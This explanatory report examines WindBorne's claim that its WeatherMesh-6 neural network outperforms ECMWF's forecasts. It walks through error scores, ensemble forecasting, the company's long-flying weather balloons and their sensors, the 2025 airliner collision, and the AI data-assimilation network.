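# WindBorne's AI weather forecasts compared with government systems

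## What WindBorne announced, and how weather forecasts are made

WeatherMesh-6 is a neural network that forecasts global weather. WindBorne Systems, a US company that also flies weather balloons, released it on 1 June 2026 and reported that it had outscored both forecasting systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF is an intergovernmental body with 35 member and co-operating states, and forecasters widely treat its forecasts as the benchmark. Its older system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Its newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network like WindBorne's.

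WindBorne's announcement, *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (2026), reports that WeatherMesh-6 forecasts 2-metre temperature (the air temperature two metres above the ground) as accurately 4.5 days ahead as IFS does one day ahead. WindBorne also reports that from July 2025 through March 2026, the error of WeatherMesh-6 was up to 38% lower than that of IFS and up to 32% lower than that of AIFS. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean, which is roughly how far the average of many parallel forecasts typically misses. WindBorne ran the comparison itself, and its model was more accurate for every variable and at every lead time it evaluated (lead time is the time between a forecast's start and the moment it predicts).

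A day later, on 2 June, the news site Semafor overstated the result. It wrote that WindBorne's five-day forecasts were reportedly as accurate as the one-day predictions of cutting-edge physics models, and needed far less powerful machines. This rounds WindBorne's claimed lead up from 3.5 days to four. More importantly, it omits that WindBorne claimed the 3.5-day lead only for 2-metre temperature, so readers could think it applied to forecasts in general, including rain and storms. WindBorne did claim some lead on everything it tested. Its post gives no figures on computing power, although AI models do need far less of it than physics models.

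The "up to 38%" figure is the largest gain on the scorecard for any single variable and lead time. WindBorne's public scoreboard, *WeatherMesh Benchmarks*, lists overall gains over the IFS ensemble mean of 20.0% for 2-metre temperature and 12.5% for 10-metre wind speed. Its figure for overall performance falls from 23.8% at a lead time of one day to 15.1% at ten days. These gains are still large, and they are a better guide than the maximum to what a user of the forecasts would get.

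WindBorne also writes that forecast skill has historically advanced by about a day of lead time per decade, and that WeatherMesh-6 therefore delivers in one model what would have taken three decades. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on Google's forecasting model of that name, uses the same historical pace. Applying that pace to 2-metre temperature alone is harder to justify. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) charts two decades of progress in IFS using a different measure, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (about half its value at sea level). WindBorne's post does not claim a 3.5-day gain in that measure.

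Rasp and colleagues also give a more conservative way to convert lower error into lead time. For upper-air variables, an error about 5% lower than their previous model's was equivalent to about six hours of lead time. At that rate, a 20% gain is roughly one day, which is how much forecasts used to improve in a decade. The conversion is rough because they used a different score and a different baseline.

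### From measurements to a score

Each of these numbers comes at the end of a chain: observations, an analysis, a forecast, and a verification.

ECMWF uses around 60 million raw measurements, called observations, for a forecast. They come from satellites, planes, boats, sea buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). These observations leave gaps, because a forecasting model needs a value for temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, all for the same moment. So forecasters take a short forecast they made a few hours earlier, which has a value everywhere, and correct it with the new observations. This step is called data assimilation, and it produces the analysis, a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment.

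The forecast starts from the analysis. If it begins at 00:00 on Monday, its prediction for noon on Friday has a lead time of 4.5 days. Once Friday has passed, someone can verify the prediction by comparing it with readings from weather stations or a gridded record of the weather.

The systems in WindBorne's comparison differ in more than one step of the forecasting process. The table lists the versions that WindBorne tested. The grid spacings of the two ECMWF ensembles come from ECMWF's announcement that its AI ensemble had gone into operation (ECMWF, 2025).

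| | IFS ensemble | AIFS ensemble | WeatherMesh-6 Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | physics equations | neural network | neural network |
| Starting state | ECMWF's physics-based data assimilation | ECMWF's physics-based data assimilation | WindBorne's own AI data assimilation |
| Grid spacing | 9 km | 31 km | about 25 km |
| Parallel forecasts | 51 | 51 | 128 |

IFS and AIFS get their starting conditions from the same source, so a difference between their scores comes mostly from the forecast step. WeatherMesh-6 differs from AIFS in its starting conditions, its neural network and its number of parallel forecasts. Any of these could contribute to the 32%, and the headline figure does not separate their effects.

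### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics model applies the equations of atmospheric motion and heat to a grid of points covering the globe, a method called numerical weather prediction. Starting from the analysis, it computes how wind, temperature and moisture at each point will change over a short time step, updates the grid, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the last lead time. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trace the idea to Cleveland Abbe in 1901 and Vilhelm Bjerknes in 1904. They describe it as deduction because the forecast follows from general laws and a starting state. A finer grid generally improves the forecast but requires more computation, which has to finish well before the weather arrives.

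A neural network learns from examples, and the usual kind contains no equations of motion. During training, it receives the state of the atmosphere at some past moment and predicts the state six hours later. An algorithm compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. After enough repetitions, the network can predict what follows from states that were not in its training data. To forecast ten days, it repeatedly uses its own output as the next input. Lang and Magnusson describe this routine for this whole generation of models in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

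The training examples have to come from a long, consistent record. Old operational analyses are poorly suited to this because ECMWF kept upgrading the system that produced them, so analyses from 1990 and 2020 differ partly because the software changed. A reanalysis avoids this problem by using one fixed system to process decades of past observations and produce an analysis for every time step. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers 1940 to the present on a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km) and uses the version of IFS that was current in 2016. Most AI models have learned only from the years since 1979, because satellite data before then are scarce and the record is less accurate.

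In *WeatherMesh-3*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained an earlier WindBorne model. They used ERA5 data from 1979 onward, holding back 2020 for testing. They first trained the model to predict only 6 and 12 hours ahead, then extended the forecasts in steps to five days. Finally, they added new input stages so it could start from the real-time analyses of ECMWF and the US weather agency NOAA instead of ERA5, which is not available in real time.

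WeatherMesh-3 does most of its calculation in a compressed representation of the weather called latent space. An encoder compresses the quarter-degree weather grid into a two-degree grid of learned numbers that have no simple physical meaning. A second part moves this representation forward by one or six hours at a time, repeating until it reaches the forecast time, and a decoder turns the result back into temperatures, winds and pressures. WeatherMesh-6 models a whole ensemble of forecasts in latent space.

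Such networks still depend on physics models. ERA5 comes from one, which fills in the atmosphere wherever observations are missing. ECMWF trains AIFS on ERA5 and IFS analyses, and starts its forecasts from an IFS analysis. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), an overview by scientists from ECMWF and other weather and research centres, finds that current AI systems still largely depend on traditional models for both training data and starting conditions. WindBorne has reduced this dependence more than most by doing its own data assimilation, but its model, which now outscores IFS, was still trained partly on ERA5, which was produced with IFS.

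A network learns from past weather what usually follows what, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note the concern that it may do badly on extreme events unlike any in its training record. A score averaged over the whole globe and many months is weak evidence of how well it forecasts such events.

### Ensembles, their mean and their error

Every analysis has errors, and even small ones grow as the forecast runs. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting describes the atmosphere as a chaotic system, in which a slight change in the starting conditions can significantly change the forecast. ECMWF therefore runs 51 forecasts at a time. One, the control, uses the best available data and the unaltered model. The other 50 use slightly different starting conditions and slightly different versions of the model. The set is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The forecast is fairly reliable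 only where the members agree.

A neural network can also use random numbers to produce varied forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Google DeepMind model that starts every time step of each ensemble member from fresh random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the weather.

The ensemble mean is the average of the members, calculated at each point. Suppose three members forecast 12, 16 and 17 °C for a town where the thermometer later shows 14. They miss by 2, 2 and 3 degrees, but their mean, 15, misses by only 1 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This is why the ensemble mean usually has the lowest RMSE of any forecast taken from an ensemble. But the mean is less realistic than the members. If they put a storm in different places, the mean shows a broad, weak disturbance instead of the sharp one in each member. Ben Bouallègue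 and colleagues point out that such a mean is not a plausible state of the atmosphere.

RMSE itself takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a forecast $f_i$ and a true value $o_i$ at each grid point $i$,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

where $w_i$ is a weight. Leave the weights equal for a moment and take three points at which the forecast is off by 1, 2 and 2 degrees. The squares are 1, 4 and 4, their mean is 3, and the square root of 3 is 1.73 degrees. Now take three points with errors of 0, 0 and 5 degrees. The misses again add up to five degrees, but the mean of the squares is 8.33 and the RMSE is 2.89. One bad miss costs more than several small ones, so a forecast that hedges does well.

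The weights correct for the way points on a latitude–longitude grid crowd together towards the poles. Without them, the Arctic would count for far more than its share of the Earth's area. WindBorne follows standard practice and weights each squared error by the cosine of the latitude. If the first of the three points above (errors 1, 2 and 2) lies on the equator and the other two lie at 60° north, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted mean of the squares is then (1 + 2 + 2) / 2 = 2.5, and the RMSE falls from 1.73 to 1.58 degrees. Du and colleagues compute one RMSE for each forecast date and average over the dates.

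Both forms of WindBorne's claim come from curves of RMSE against lead time. The percentages compare two curves at the same lead time. For example, if the IFS ensemble mean had an RMSE of 2 degrees, "38% lower" would put WeatherMesh-6 at 1.24 degrees. The 4.5-day figure comes from finding the lead time at which the error of WeatherMesh-6 rises to the error of IFS at one day. The gap between the two lead times depends on how steep the curve is, so the same percentage can correspond to a gap of hours for one variable and days for another.

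### How AI models caught up

ECMWF has issued operational forecasts since 1979 and ensemble forecasts since 1992, and its physics model, IFS, improved a little with each upgrade. The first neural networks for global weather, from about 2018, predicted only a handful of variables and were far less accurate. In 2022, a series of models, among them Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, began to rival the single high-resolution IFS forecast on many variables. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF then ran Pangu-Weather from the same analysis as IFS. Beyond three days it matched IFS on RMSE in the winter of 2022–23, though its fields were too smooth and it predicted the intensity of tropical cyclones poorly. Neural networks took longer to catch up with the ECMWF ensemble. Price and Willson (2024), in *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions with state-of-the-art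 accuracy*, reported that GenCast was more accurate than that ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. ECMWF had meanwhile built its own neural network, AIFS. It put a single-forecast version into operation on 25 February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble on 1 July 2025, the month WindBorne's evaluation window opens.

On 12 May 2026, after that window closed and less than three weeks before WindBorne's announcement, ECMWF (2026) replaced both of its systems with new versions, IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2, so the 38% and the 32% refer to the older versions. Rasp and colleagues tested Google's WeatherNext 3 against the new AIFS ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was better on all upper-air variables, by about 10% on average in the first forecast week, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score treats the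 whole ensemble as a probability forecast and is lower for a better one. Dueben and colleagues wrote in June that the improvement in AI scores is starting to slow after the initial surge, while Rasp and colleagues see the accelerated pace continuing.

### The company

A group of Stanford graduates founded WindBorne in 2019, after student projects in which they flew modified latex balloons record distances. The company sold atmospheric data to NOAA and the US Air Force before it had a forecasting model, and it was still presenting itself as a balloon-data business when it raised $6 million in June 2023. It released the first WeatherMesh model in February 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *Little-known startup takes the AI weather prediction crown*, reported the company's figure that the model was 11% more accurate than GraphCast on key measures. WindBorne had about 100 balloons at the time. It raised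 $15 million that June and named the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures as lead investor. In August 2026 it announced a further $37 million from investors led by Khosla Ventures and the asset manager Galvanize, which took its total funding past $62 million. By then it had more than 600 balloons in the air. The Next Web's *WindBorne's AI beats the government's weather forecasts* put the company's valuation at $250 million. Trading firms were among the first commercial buyers of its forecasts, so a company that keeps its own scoreboard has a financial interest in ranking first on it. WindBorne also still sells balloon data. In the autumn the US Air Force signed a contract for the data worth up to $48.7 million through September 2033, though Infobae reported that it committed only $1.7 million at signing.

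## Collecting observations with long-flying balloons

Direct measurements of the air high above the oceans are among the hardest observations to get for weather forecasts. Most upper-air profiles (columns of readings through the air) come from radiosondes, small instruments that hang below a balloon and radio back temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as it rises. Roughly 1,300 stations worldwide launch about 2,000 of them a day (Adamkiewicz and Sushko, 2026, *Skysail*). Each balloon rises once, bursts after about two hours and falls, so every profile requires a balloon, an instrument and a crew's time. Crews work from fixed stations, and the open ocean has almost none. Aircraft can drop similar instruments, called dropsondes, over the sea, but the flights are expensive. Satellites cover the whole ocean, but they record radiation, and forecasters have to infer the temperature and humidity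 at each height from it.

Radiosondes give a detailed profile from the ground up near each station once or twice a day, but they miss whatever happens between launches or far from a station. WindBorne built its Global Sounding Balloon to make dozens of profiles in one flight while drifting out over the sea.

### How the balloon climbs, sinks and steers

The balloon has no engine. WindBorne only partly fills the envelope at launch, which leaves the gas room to expand. As the balloon climbs, the air thins and the gas expands in the same proportion, so the balloon always displaces the same mass of air. Until the envelope is full, its lift is the same at every height:

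$$L = m_g\,g\left(\frac{M_a}{M_g}-1\right)$$

Here $m_g$ is the mass of the lifting gas, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $M_a$ and $M_g$ are the molar masses of air and of the gas. The balloon keeps rising if the lift exceeds its weight even slightly, and keeps sinking if the lift falls short. The flight computer vents gas to make the balloon descend and drops silica sand to make it climb.

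Adamkiewicz and Sushko, who both work at WindBorne, calculate that 15 grams of surplus lift raises the balloon at 0.8 metres per second at a height of 2 km, and at 1.3 metres per second at 10 km, where the thinner air resists less. Turning from a descent to a climb at the same speed requires dropping 30 grams of sand. On an ordinary flight in April 2025, each turn at the bottom of a profile used an average of 35 grams. A balloon carries roughly 1 kg of sand, enough for about thirty climbs.

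A WindBorne balloon takes readings both as it rises and as it descends. WindBorne's *Flight W-2162* describes a balloon that made 55 soundings (vertical profiles) in thirteen days in January 2025, travelled 480 km vertically and nearly circled the globe. The average flight between July 2024 and June 2025 lasted about seven days.

The balloon drifts with the wind, so WindBorne steers it by choosing a height at which the wind blows the right way. On 1 August 2026, after several failed attempts, the company used this method to put a balloon into the eye of Typhoon Dolphin in the western Pacific. Burg (2026) describes the flight in *Landing a WindBorne Balloon in the Eye of Typhoon Dolphin*. The team kept the balloon above 20 km, where fast easterly winds carried it towards the storm, and lowered it a few kilometres to slow or turn it. They timed the descent using a NOAA hurricane model with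 a grid spacing of about 3 km. The balloon circled three times inside the eye, sank to perhaps 8 metres above the sea and measured a pressure of 929 hPa. It then drifted into the surrounding wall of storms, recorded a sustained wind of 155 miles per hour (about 250 km/h) and stopped transmitting. Such readings are valuable to hurricane forecasters, but one flight will hardly change a global accuracy score.

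### A wing to save sand

The amount of sand a balloon carries limits how many profiles it can make. In November 2026 Adamkiewicz and Sushko described a way to use less sand by hanging a wing of about 0.6 square metres on a 450-metre tether below the balloon. The balloon moves with the wind at its own height and drags the wing along, so the difference between the winds at the two heights makes air flow over the wing. The wing lifts the whole system when its nose is up and pulls it lower when its nose is down.

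The force grows with the square of the wind difference. A turn needs about 30 grams of force. At a height of 10 km, a difference of 1 metre per second gives about 13 grams, and 2 metres per second gives about 52. Adamkiewicz and Sushko checked 8,006 balloon profiles to see how often the wind difference is large enough. Between 2 and 10 km up, the median difference across 500 metres of height was 2.6 metres per second. At 11% of levels it was below 1 metre per second, too little to be much use.

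One test balloon made eleven profiles in 43 hours without dropping sand or venting gas, though it had to wait about a day for a large enough difference in wind. Another made 24 profiles in eight days. Adamkiewicz and Sushko report that it used about 3 grams of sand per turn, but this excludes 54 grams for adjustments after launch and 127 grams lost when the control software commanded a faster climb than the wing could manage. Including everything it dropped before its final descent, the balloon used about 10 grams per profile, still less than a third of the usual amount.

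Reliability is the main obstacle. Only 14 of 42 launches between August 2023 and August 2025 produced a working wing, and the most common failure was in letting out the tether. The wing also swings like a pendulum every 40 seconds, and WindBorne has to filter that motion out of the wind readings.

### What the sensors measure, and how well

The standard balloon carries four pressure sensors, two humidity sensors and one temperature sensor, a glass bead 0.7 mm across. The bead hangs more than 9 metres below the balloon to keep it away from the balloon's warmth. The balloon needs no wind sensor because it moves with the air and satellite positioning tracks its movement. It averages its readings every 10 seconds, or about every 10 metres of height in a typical profile. It sends the data in batches every one to seven minutes through the Iridium satellite network, and users normally have them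 within 15 minutes.

Spisak, Riedel and colleagues (2026) tested the sensors and reported the results in *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons*. Most of the researchers work for WindBorne, and some are from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA. The table gives three of their measures of error.

| | Laboratory calibration | Two balloons launched together | Balloon against ERA5 |
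|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.91 °C |
| Relative humidity | 2 points | 2.5 points | 13 points |
| Pressure | 0.2 hPa | 0.25 hPa | 0.36 hPa |
| Wind | not applicable | 0.4 m/s | about 2.5 m/s in each direction |

The laboratory figures come from comparing the sensors with reference instruments in test chambers, and about 95% of errors should fall within these figures. For the paired launches, Spisak and colleagues released two balloons side by side five times and compared the measurements from their first climbs. The balloons drifted up to several kilometres apart, so some of the difference was real variation in the air. But the test cannot detect errors that both sensors share.

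In May 2025 WindBorne and Scripps compared WindBorne's sensors with another maker's instruments, standard Vaisala radiosondes, in flights from a pier in San Diego. They used three arrangements: both instruments under an ordinary balloon, both under a WindBorne balloon, and one under each. Temperatures differed consistently by a couple of tenths of a degree, and humidity by a small amount. Modifying the equipment for the test spoiled the pressure readings on one flight and added noise to the wind readings on another. The results are reassuring, but they come from only three flights at one site.

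The ERA5 column compares each balloon reading from July 2024 to June 2025 with the reanalysis at the same place and time. These differences are much larger because they include ERA5's own errors and the mismatch between a point in the air and a whole grid cell. ERA5 did not use the balloons' readings, so it is a mostly independent check.

The comparison with ERA5 is less independent for temperature. Sunlight warms the glass bead by roughly 0.5 to 3 °C during a typical profile, and WindBorne subtracts an estimate of this warming. Spisak and colleagues tuned that estimate by fitting five coefficients to ERA5, using data from 400 flights, so an error in ERA5 could carry over into the corrected daytime readings. The balloons' temperatures were within about 0.1 °C of ERA5 on average, but the tuning makes this agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

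The fairest comparison is by Spisak and colleagues, who checked both the balloons and US radiosondes against ERA5 for November 2025. The differences from ERA5 followed similar patterns at most heights but were slightly larger for the balloons, as expected, because ERA5 takes in radiosonde data. For temperature and wind, the balloons appear to be about as good as radiosondes. Humidity is their weakest measurement. It averaged 2 to 3 points higher than in ERA5, and Spisak and colleagues found no instrument fault that would explain the difference.

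A sensor that flies for weeks could also drift out of calibration. Spisak and colleagues sorted the balloons' differences from ERA5 by time since launch and found no general worsening, though the temperature readings became slightly colder relative to ERA5. Older balloons spend more time cruising at around 12 km, so the effects of age and height are hard to separate. The average flight lasts seven days, so the evidence about the longest flights is also more limited.

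Simpler faults cause more data loss. On fewer than 5% of flights in a typical month, the sensors fail to drop down on their wire, and WindBorne has to discard all the temperature and humidity readings from those flights. Humidity readings also often fail during the day when a balloon floats at a constant height, because the sun heats the sensor housing and little air flows past to cool it.

### A growing fleet, unevenly spread

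WindBorne began keeping a permanent fleet in the air in early 2023. The fleet averaged 90 balloons aloft in December 2025. Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues, presenting for WindBorne, reported more than 600 in June 2026, but *This Weather Startup Is Beating the World's Top Forecaster* (Small, 2026) put the number at roughly 400 early that month. In October, *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported about 700.

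The balloon readings available during WindBorne's test of WeatherMesh-6 came from a much smaller fleet than the one in the news when the result was announced in June. WindBorne had 81 balloons in the air on 21 January 2026, well into the test period. The fleet's size in summer 2025, when the period began, is less certain. In August 2026 WindBorne wrote that the fleet had tripled in twelve months, which implies about 200 balloons a year earlier and a sharp fall by December.

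The number of balloons is also a poor measure of how much they observe. Adamkiewicz and Sushko point out that a balloon floating at one height travels with the same pocket of air and collects little new information. The number of soundings is a better measure, and *WindBorne Atlas* (Hutchinson, 2026), a WindBorne presentation at ECMWF, puts it at about 30,000 a month, or 1,000 a day. That is half the daily number of radiosonde launches, though Hutchinson puts the fleet at only a quarter the size of the radiosonde network.

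Most of the readings come from the Northern Hemisphere. During a 2025–26 campaign to study atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain and snow), the fleet made over 36,000 profiles worldwide, more than 14,000 of them over the North Pacific. This concentration is useful for forecasts on the US west coast but leaves the southern oceans thinly covered.

The readings are also spread unevenly by height. Hutchinson's snapshot for 26 June 2026 has about 10,000 observations near 150 hPa, some 13.5 km up, but only 1,000 near 600 hPa, about 4 km up. In July 2026 balloons usually stopped descending and climbed again 1,500 to 2,000 metres above the ground, even in clear weather. WindBorne was testing descents to about 700 metres over Texas and 300 metres over the ocean, and expected to extend lower descents to all its profiling flights by the winter. The headline result is for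 temperature 2 metres above the ground, so any help from the balloons has come mostly through better knowledge of the air far above.

Bad weather leaves another gap in the observations. Rain and ice weigh a balloon down, and it must drop sand to escape, which shortens the flight. WindBorne therefore uses forecasts to steer balloons around such weather or keep them above the clouds. As a result, it gets fewer profiles from inside the storms that people most want forecast. Dropsondes may help, since they can fall through nearly any weather. WindBorne had released 20 from its balloons by July 2026 and planned to put three on some flights that autumn.

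### Who buys the data

NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, buys WindBorne's balloon readings through the National Mesonet Program. Since August 2025 the agency has fed them into its physics model, the Global Forecast System, and Weather Service forecasters can view the profiles directly. NOAA receives only about 3,300 of the 30,000 soundings a month, according to Hutchinson, so WindBorne's own model can draw on about nine times as many.

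The US Air Force's contract with WindBorne is worth up to $48.7 million, but beyond the first $1.7 million, the Air Force pays only if it orders more data for particular regions and periods. Infobae reported that the Air Force awarded the contract without competing bids. Andrey Sushko, WindBorne's technology chief, said the government had judged WindBorne the only company able to supply the data. He described the contract largely as a way to sustain the fleet's growth and pay for better hardware. NOAA and the Air Force had earlier helped fund the development of the balloon and its sensors.

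### The collision over Utah

On 16 October 2025, a United Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Denver to Los Angeles struck an object at 36,000 feet (about 11 km) near Moab, Utah. WindBorne later said it believed the object was one of its balloons. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the impact damaged the first officer's windshield and showered both pilots with glass. The captain had minor cuts on one arm, and the other 111 people on board were unhurt. The cabin stayed pressurized, and the plane landed safely in Salt Lake City.

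WindBorne had launched the balloon from Spokane, Washington, the previous morning. For the last hour before contact ended, it had stayed between 35,800 and 36,200 feet, at the airliner's cruising altitude. It was drifting north-east on a 73-knot wind while the plane flew south-west at 395 knots, so their closing speed was roughly 470 knots (870 km/h). The notice warning pilots about launches from Spokane had expired almost 14 hours earlier. In August 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause.

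US and international rules exempt unpowered weather balloons with a payload below about four pounds from most requirements, and WindBorne's balloon weighed 2.4 pounds. Aircraft windshields must be able to keep out a four-pound bird, but the collision with the balloon still sent glass into the cockpit. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Reuters that the collision "in the wrong situation could have been really devastating".

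Within days, WindBorne changed its flight software so that balloons no longer hover between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, which cut the fleet's time at those heights by about half, according to its *UA1093 Update* (2025). The company also sends air traffic controllers automatic position reports every two hours and feeds live aircraft positions into its flight system. In November 2025 it was still testing the software that would steer balloons away from planes. WindBorne's *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025) describes a long, thin sand container that spreads the force of an impact.

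Halving the time at airliner heights may not have reduced total exposure, because the fleet has grown so much. If each balloon now spends half as long there, 600 balloons spend about three times as many hours there as 90 did before the change, or 1.5 times as many as 200 did. The risk now depends heavily on how well the avoidance software works.

### Cuts to the public network

While WindBorne was expanding, the US National Weather Service was launching fewer radiosondes. Cutbacks began in 2025, and staff shortages and broken facilities left large areas from the Great Plains westward without morning launches for months. Many stations launched later in the day instead, which still produced a profile, but not at the hour that World Meteorological Organization standards require.

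The Weather Service then ordered its stations to return to the standard schedule from 1 November 2026. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, found morning profiles from nearly the whole contiguous United States from that day on. CBS News reported in *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* that offices nationwide had to launch every 12 hours again. As far as Gerard knew, Alaska was still short of launches, which can also affect winter forecasts for the rest of North America.

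The Weather Service maintained that its forecasts had not suffered. Gerard calls the evidence on computer models mixed, but conversations with colleagues have convinced him that the gaps made many forecasters less confident in their data and models. He sees WindBorne's balloons as a supplement to the restored network. They can reach places where nobody launches radiosondes, while radiosondes take readings from the ground up, at the same sites and hours each time.

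The cutbacks also overlapped with WindBorne's test of WeatherMesh-6, so ECMWF's forecasts started with fewer US morning profiles than they would have a few years earlier. Nobody has measured whether this affected the comparison.

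## Estimating the present state of the atmosphere

Balloon readings can improve a forecast only after data assimilation has incorporated them into the analysis that the forecast starts from. WindBorne does this with its own neural network, but that network starts from an ECMWF analysis, and ten of the eleven kinds of observation it adds come from outside the company.

### Combining a forecast with a measurement

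Suppose a forecast from six hours ago gives a temperature of −20 °C for a point 5.5 km above the North Pacific. Forecasters call this value the background. A balloon passing through the same point measures −18 °C. To combine the two values, a forecaster needs to know how far off each tends to be. If such forecasts are typically off by 1 °C and the balloon by 0.5 °C, their error variances (average squared errors) are 1 and 0.25.

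Write $x_b$ for the background, $y$ for the observation, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ for their error variances. The analysis $x_a$ is then

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - x_b), \qquad K=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

Here the weight $K$ is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the analysis is −18.4 °C, 80% of the way from the background to the balloon reading.

The formula for $K$ comes from minimizing the error of the result. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the analysis has an error variance of

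$$(1-K)^2\,\sigma_b^2 + K^2\,\sigma_o^2$$

and no other value of $K$ makes this smaller. In the example it comes to 0.2, a typical error of 0.45 °C, which is better than either the forecast or the balloon alone.

The first balloon cut the typical error from 1 to 0.45 °C. A second, equally accurate balloon at the same point would cut it only to 0.33 °C. Observations help most where there are few others, but they can also make the analysis worse. If the first balloon's typical error were really 2 °C and the system still gave it a weight of 0.8, the analysis would typically be off by 1.6 °C, compared with 1 °C if the system had ignored the balloon.

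A real analysis contains many millions of values, most of them with no observation nearby, so each correction has to spread to other grid points. If the background's errors at the balloon's position and at a neighbouring grid point have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the neighbour gets half the correction, 0.8 °C. Errors in different variables are also correlated, so a temperature reading can adjust the wind estimate too. Satellites measure radiation, so a physics-based system calculates the radiation that the satellite would have recorded if the background were correct and compares it with the actual measurement.

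### WindBorne's assimilation network

In a physics-based system, scientists specify the error variances and correlations or estimate them from an ensemble. WindBorne's network instead learns from past data how strongly each observation should change the background.

WindBorne says that an earlier version, which it tested with its WeatherMesh-4 model, does this in two phases. In the encoding phase, the network maps the background and every type of observation into a latent space. This space is a mesh that divides the globe into cells of equal area, with one copy of the mesh for each pressure level. Each mesh point holds a list of learned numbers that represents the region around it. Several observations often fall in the same region, so the network merges them into one list using attention, a calculation that scores how relevant each input is to the point being updated and combines the inputs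 according to those scores. The scores work roughly like $K$ in the example above, except that they depend on all the data and nobody sets them in advance.

In the assimilation phase, the network corrects the background in three attention steps:

- Each observation type exchanges information with the background separately, so that the types do not yet affect one another.
- At each location, the network combines all the observation types at all pressure levels and updates the background.
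- Information then passes between locations, so that a correction in one place can affect its surroundings.

*Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons on the February 2026 AR* (Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the assimilation in WeatherMesh-6 as a loop of such attention steps. The background starts as an analysis from ECMWF's IFS ensemble. WeatherMesh-6 moves it forward in time and corrects it with newer observations, repeating both steps until it reaches the present. In the study, the model made a correction every three hours over the 18 hours before the forecast began. It can finish the assimilation and a ten-day forecast in as little as five minutes.

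The earlier version produced one corrected state, whereas WeatherMesh-6 produces several ensemble members at once, each a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere. In the temperature example, it would give several values scattered around −18.4 °C. If the scatter is the right size, the members are close together where good observations are plentiful and further apart where they are scarce. WindBorne says these uncertainty estimates are calibrated, but its published CRPS results are for the finished forecasts, so they reflect the forecasting network as well as the starting states.

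### Eleven kinds of observation

Burg and colleagues list all the data that WeatherMesh-6 assimilates. WindBorne added data from two satellite instruments, AMSR2 and CrIS, with this version.

| Observation type | What it contributes | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| AMSU-A (microwave) | temperature at different heights | US and European satellites |
| ATMS (microwave) | temperature and humidity at different heights | US satellites |
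| MWHS (microwave) | humidity at different heights | Chinese satellites |
| AMSR2 (microwave) | ocean surface and precipitation | a Japanese satellite |
| IASI (infrared) | detailed temperature and humidity profiles | European satellites |
| CrIS (infrared) | detailed temperature and humidity profiles | US satellites |
| GPS radio occultation | temperature and humidity, from the bending of GPS signals | satellites of several operators |
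| Atmospheric motion vectors | wind, from the movement of clouds | weather satellites of several countries |
| Surface reports | pressure, temperature, humidity and wind | airports, weather stations and buoys |
| Radiosondes | profiles of temperature, humidity and wind | mostly national weather services |
| Global Sounding Balloons | profiles of temperature, humidity and wind | WindBorne |

WeatherMesh-6 encodes the balloon readings as innovations, which are the observed values minus the values the background predicts for the same places ($y - x_b$ in the formula). In the example, the network receives +2 °C, the amount by which the background was too cold. A network that received only the raw −18 °C would need many examples to learn what temperature to expect at that height, place and season before it could treat the reading as unusually warm. Satellites have carried AMSU-A since 1998, but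 the balloons' continuous record begins only in 2023. WindBorne says that innovations let the model learn more efficiently from this limited history.

Innovations also help find faults. If a sensor's readings keep differing from the background in the same direction, either the sensor or the forecast has a bias. Spisak and colleagues thank scientists at ECMWF and the UK Met Office for comparing balloon readings with those centers' own analyses. The comparisons exposed errors in WindBorne's data processing, which the company then fixed.

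### A test against ECMWF's analysis

WindBorne compared the earlier version of its network with ECMWF's assimilation by running the same forecasting model, WeatherMesh-4, from two starting states. The first was ECMWF's high-resolution analysis for the start time. WindBorne's network produced the second by taking the ECMWF analysis from six hours earlier and correcting it with observations from three hours before to three hours after the start time. According to WindBorne, ECMWF's own analysis uses observations from the same six-hour window.

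Twelve hours into the forecast, the runs from WindBorne's starting state had a 3.5% lower RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level than those from ECMWF's. Both sets of runs used the same forecasting model, WeatherMesh-4, so the difference came from the starting states. WindBorne had fine-tuned the model on ECMWF analyses, which should have favoured ECMWF's starting state if it favoured either. To the company's knowledge, no AI assimilation system had previously achieved a lower RMSE than ECMWF's. But the figure is for one variable at one lead time, and WindBorne's network was improving on an ECMWF analysis, so the test does not show how well it would do without one.

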